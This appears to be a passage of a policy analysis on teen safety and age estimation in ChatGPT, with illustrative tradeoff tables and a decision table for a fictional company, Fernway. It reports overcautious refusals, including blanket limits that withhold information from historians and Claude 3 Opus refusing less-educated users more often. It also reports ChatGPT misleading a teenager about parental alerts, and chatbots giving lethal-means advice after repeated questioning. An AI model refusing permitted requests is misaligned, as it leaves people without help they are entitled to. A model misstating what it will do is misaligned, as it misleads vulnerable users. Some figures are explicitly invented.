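The burden falls on people whom OpenAI refers to the police by mistake, and nobody outside the company knows how many there are. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that there was no baseline either. The total doesn't show how many of those people were dangerous. OpenAI has promised a safety report for 2027, which would be more useful if it included what the police found.

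A mistaken referral can do damage. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article that argues for a duty to report, accepts that a visit from officers may startle someone and escalate into serious harm. It proposes that experts screen each case first. Michael Geist's blog (2026) objects to making companies liable for failing to report, because liability would encourage them to watch private conversations more closely.

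*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, expects that a legal duty to report would send police more ambiguous messages than they could handle. It also points out that police in Tumbler Ridge already knew about the attacker's mental health crises and the guns in the home. OpenAI's information might still have made them act.

Fear of a referral may also keep people from talking when they need to. Huxiu raises this possibility, although it reports that OpenAI refers threats against others and not self-harm. For users under 18, however, OpenAI has reserved the option of contacting the authorities about imminent self-harm if it can't reach the parents. If a man with violent thoughts stops mentioning them to ChatGPT, he loses a chance to be talked out of violence, and OpenAI can't warn anyone.

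### Refusals that withhold information

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including how attackers obtained their weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that these limits apply regardless of age. They also apply whatever the user's reason for asking, so a historian gets the same answer as a would-be imitator. Both can find the details elsewhere, which weakens the case for the limit as well as the complaint against it.

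There is little direct evidence that ChatGPT's teen version blocks sexual-health advice or answers to a teenager who thinks he might be gay, though many people worry that filters for sexual content will do this. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* found the chatbot's advice on coming out and puberty generally age-appropriate. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding covers only one product, and all the test accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area.

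Refusals about self-harm are hard to judge. In one test prompt, a user described a deep cut and asked only how to bandage it without telling their mother. Refusing could leave the wound untreated, but a plain answer could help a child hide the injury. A safeguard can also burden some users more than others. For example, Claude 3 Opus refused more questions from people with less education and weaker English.

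### Treating adults like adults

Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, compares talking to an AI with talking to a doctor or lawyer, and wants similar legal protection for such conversations. He also thinks adults should be free to use ChatGPT as they want, within very broad limits. In his view, the model should engage in flirtatious conversation if an adult asks for it. It shouldn't normally give instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide.

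For teenagers, Altman puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom, so the chatbot should refuse even the story. He admits that asking adults for ID is a "privacy compromise" but considers it worthwhile. The age check allows the company to restrict teenagers without restricting everyone.

His argument is fairly strong. Most adults will never come to harm, so a restriction burdens them without benefiting them. Some would lose a lot, as the protests over GPT-4o's retirement showed. It is also insulting for a company to decide that a forty-year-old can't handle a love story. And Fortune reports that Altman still intends to treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

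The opposing view gives priority to the people least able to protect themselves. A capable adult who finds Wren's default too cautious can change a setting or choose another product in a few minutes. A man in a manic episode may not realise that anything is wrong, and with a permissive default he could lose his savings or his life.

Vaishnavi J argues in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that teenagers' safety should come first. Psychologists quoted in OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) also warn about vulnerable adults. One of them, Ursula Whiteside, says chatbots' behaviour gets worse over long conversations, and they may give advice about lethal means after repeated questions. Isolated adults can keep up such long conversations as easily as teenagers can.

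Both sides accept stricter rules for children and special care for people in crisis. They disagree about how much to restrict people who are probably fine to protect those who aren't. Letting adults opt out of a cautious default helps, but the man who trusts Wren more than his doctor will opt out too.

### Moving the threshold

An age check can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. The Decoder, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. If the system also misclassified 3% of 800 million adults as minors (an invented rate), 24 million adults would face restrictions or have to prove their age. They would make up about a fifth of the accounts in the teen version.

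The 12 million figure is based on the assumption that every minor depends on the age estimate to be placed in the teen version. The true number could be much lower, because minors who give their real age go into that version anyway.

A system like this typically scores each account on how likely its owner is to be a minor and puts everyone above a chosen threshold into the teen version. Lowering the threshold catches more minors but also misclassifies more adults. A better model could reduce both errors, but with the same model the company can only trade one for the other. The high and low thresholds in this table are invented too.

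| Threshold | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% (20 million) | 1% (8 million) | 28 million |
| Middle | 12% (12 million) | 3% (24 million) | 36 million |
| Low | 5% (5 million) | 8% (64 million) | 69 million |

Fernway would make the fewest errors overall with the high threshold, mainly because adults outnumber minors eight to one. But that threshold gives the adult version to one minor in five.

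Moving from high to middle catches 8 million more minors and restricts 16 million more adults. That is worthwhile if missing a minor is more than twice as bad as restricting an adult. Moving from middle to low catches another 7 million minors but restricts another 40 million adults, so missing a minor would have to be almost six times as bad for that move to be worthwhile.

### Which mistake is worse

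Most minors who get the adult version will use it for things like homework and come to no harm, so the average harm may be small. But a few may suffer very severe harm, including death, which is irreversible. An adult who is wrongly restricted can usually fix the mistake by verifying her age with a selfie, but if she submits a passport scan and it leaks, she can't undo the leak.

The adult has also agreed to use a product with an age check, and can see the restriction and usually remove it. A thirteen-year-old who enters a false birthday has hardly consented, and may not recognise the danger.

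To compare the thresholds properly, Fernway needs to estimate the size of the losses as well as the number of people affected. Suppose one in 10,000 minors treated as adults suffers a loss equivalent to $50,000 that the teen version would have prevented, and each restricted adult loses the equivalent of $2 in time and annoyance.

| Change | Minors spared a serious loss | Value to them | Cost to adults |
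|---|---|---|---|
| High to middle | 800 | $40 million | $32 million |
| Middle to low | 700 | $35 million | $80 million |

If every dollar counts equally, Fernway should choose the middle threshold. The first change is worth its cost and the second isn't.

Giving priority to the worst off changes the answer. We use the function from the voting example, f(I) = −1/I, and again assume that people start at a level worth $60,000 a year and that those seriously harmed fall to $10,000. Each dollar a harmed minor loses then counts six times as much as a dollar a restricted adult loses. The second change is now worth the equivalent of $210 million and costs $80 million, so the low threshold is better.

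But the worst-off people may not all be minors. Suppose one in 50,000 of the newly restricted adults also suffers a $50,000 loss, perhaps because a thief steals her identity documents. The second change would then harm 800 adults, adding the equivalent of $240 million to its cost. The rule that favoured the low threshold would now favour the middle one. Fernway therefore has to look for severe losses on both sides before it decides who is worst off.

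### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of protections and features within ChatGPT that it applies to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. The protections reduce graphic violence, risky viral challenges, content promoting extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot also shouldn't encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A study mode guides pupils through homework, and parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts, which now cover eating disorders.

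ChatGPT for Teens discusses suicidal thoughts, although the headline of Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) described a chatbot that "doesn’t talk about sex or suicide". The quality of its answers about suicidal thoughts was one of the main things Common Sense Media tested.

Its testers ran the same prompts in July and early August, then again between 25 August and 28 September. Three psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. These are the results for those 201 prompts, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

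| The answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any resource (hotline, professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six answers and could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines is harder to attribute to chance, especially for depression, where the share fell from 63% to 3%. The share also fell for suicide and self-harm, from 88% to 77%, but rose for substance use, from 4% to 58%.

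ChatGPT's answers were often good in substance. Clinical reviewers thought some were better than before, and ChatGPT generally didn't provide self-harm methods or starvation diets. Common Sense Media still rated the product an "unacceptable risk", largely because it missed too many crises. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not explain the differences. It also didn't measure how closely its scorers agreed.

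In the alert test that OpenAI disputes, staff posed as four teenagers in crisis on new accounts for up to an hour and received no alerts. They received four alerts during the rest of the testing, which lasted weeks. Before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. The two alerts after the launch came within an hour.

OpenAI attributes the problem to the delay before alerts become active, and has since updated its help page to say that accounts must be linked for about three hours first. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, though this doesn't appear to have made its assessment more lenient.

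Amara, a 14-year-old invented for testing, has an abusive father and her mother is dead. The tester playing her wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media counts the lack of a parental alert as a failure, and for most families it would be, but for a real Amara, an alert to her father might have been the most dangerous thing the product could do. She needs an alert that reaches somebody else, such as a school counsellor. In another test, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents even though alerts were switched on, which could mislead a teenager like Amara into disclosing something she would otherwise have kept to herself.

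Parents who overestimate a safeguard may also watch their children less closely. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré that if parents believe the announcements, they will expect the chatbot to tell them when their child is in trouble.

The tests also cast doubt on the age estimates. Staff registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as locker combinations and middle-school homework. In some prompts, they said the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this but never switched an account to the teen version. A week may be too short, since the estimate relies partly on an account's history. If so, a child who joins with a false birthday has no protection in the first week, and the 12% figure may be too optimistic for such children.

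Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work, and to treat all users as underage until it has verified that they are adults. That would move more of the burden onto adults and onto pupils who have nobody at home to help with homework, a group OpenAI emphasises in its launch announcement. OpenAI reports that 18 million people a week use ChatGPT's interactive maths and science lessons, though presumably not all of them are teenagers.

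A different criticism is that the protections stop at 18. An isolated seventeen-year-old has a chatbot that is supposed to discourage dependence, but on her next birthday she becomes eligible for the adult version, even if she is just as lonely. The expert council's objection to erotica reflected a fear that users, including adults, would become dependent. Using age as a proxy for vulnerability also misses adults such as a 35-year-old in psychosis.

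OpenAI could apply the teen rules to everyone, but adults who want romantic stories could no longer get them. It could instead respond to signs of risk in users of any age. It already plans to make ChatGPT more cautious when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, and could do the same for signs of mania or growing dependence. The company would then have to search adults' conversations for signs of illness, the kind of intrusion Altman wants to protect them from. Because such crises are rare, the searches would also flag many healthy people.

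### A table for the decision

Fernway can record all this on one page, with a row for each group that gains or loses. The "who pays" column lists those who bear the costs, and the "who was heard" column lists names and dates. Langreo (2026) covered an OpenAI forum on responsible AI for teenagers, held seven weeks after the launch with a panel of four professionals. A fair "who was heard" entry for that event would be "four experts, after launch".

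The last column needs an event or number that someone has agreed to check, written down before the launch. Otherwise Fernway can explain away any bad result. The example below covers a plan to estimate Wren users' ages, ask for ID when an adult appeals, and alert linked parents in a crisis. Its entries are invented, and the last row is blank so that another group can be added.

| Group | Benefit | Harm | Who pays | Who was heard | What would reopen the decision |
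|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors who gave an adult's birthday | Teen rules, if the estimate catches them | Full version of Wren if it doesn't | The child and family | Two school counsellors, in March | A test in which more than 10% get through |
| Teenagers at risk at home | Possible help in a crisis | An alert reaches an abusive parent | The teenager | Nobody yet | One credible report of violence after an alert |
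| Adults taken for minors | None | Lost features, or a selfie | The adult, in time and privacy | 200 subscribers, by survey | More than 3% of adults affected, or any leak of IDs |
| Adults without accepted ID | None | No way out of the teen version | The adult | A migrants' charity, in April | More than one appeal in ten fails for lack of papers |
| Adults in crisis | None from the age check | They keep the full version of Wren | The adult, relatives and public services | One clinician, paid by Fernway | Three similar incidents in a quarter |
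| People in uploaded photographs | None from the age check | Sexual images made by adult users | The person depicted and perhaps an insurer | A victims' organisation, in March | Any successful attempt in the three-month test |
| | | | | | |
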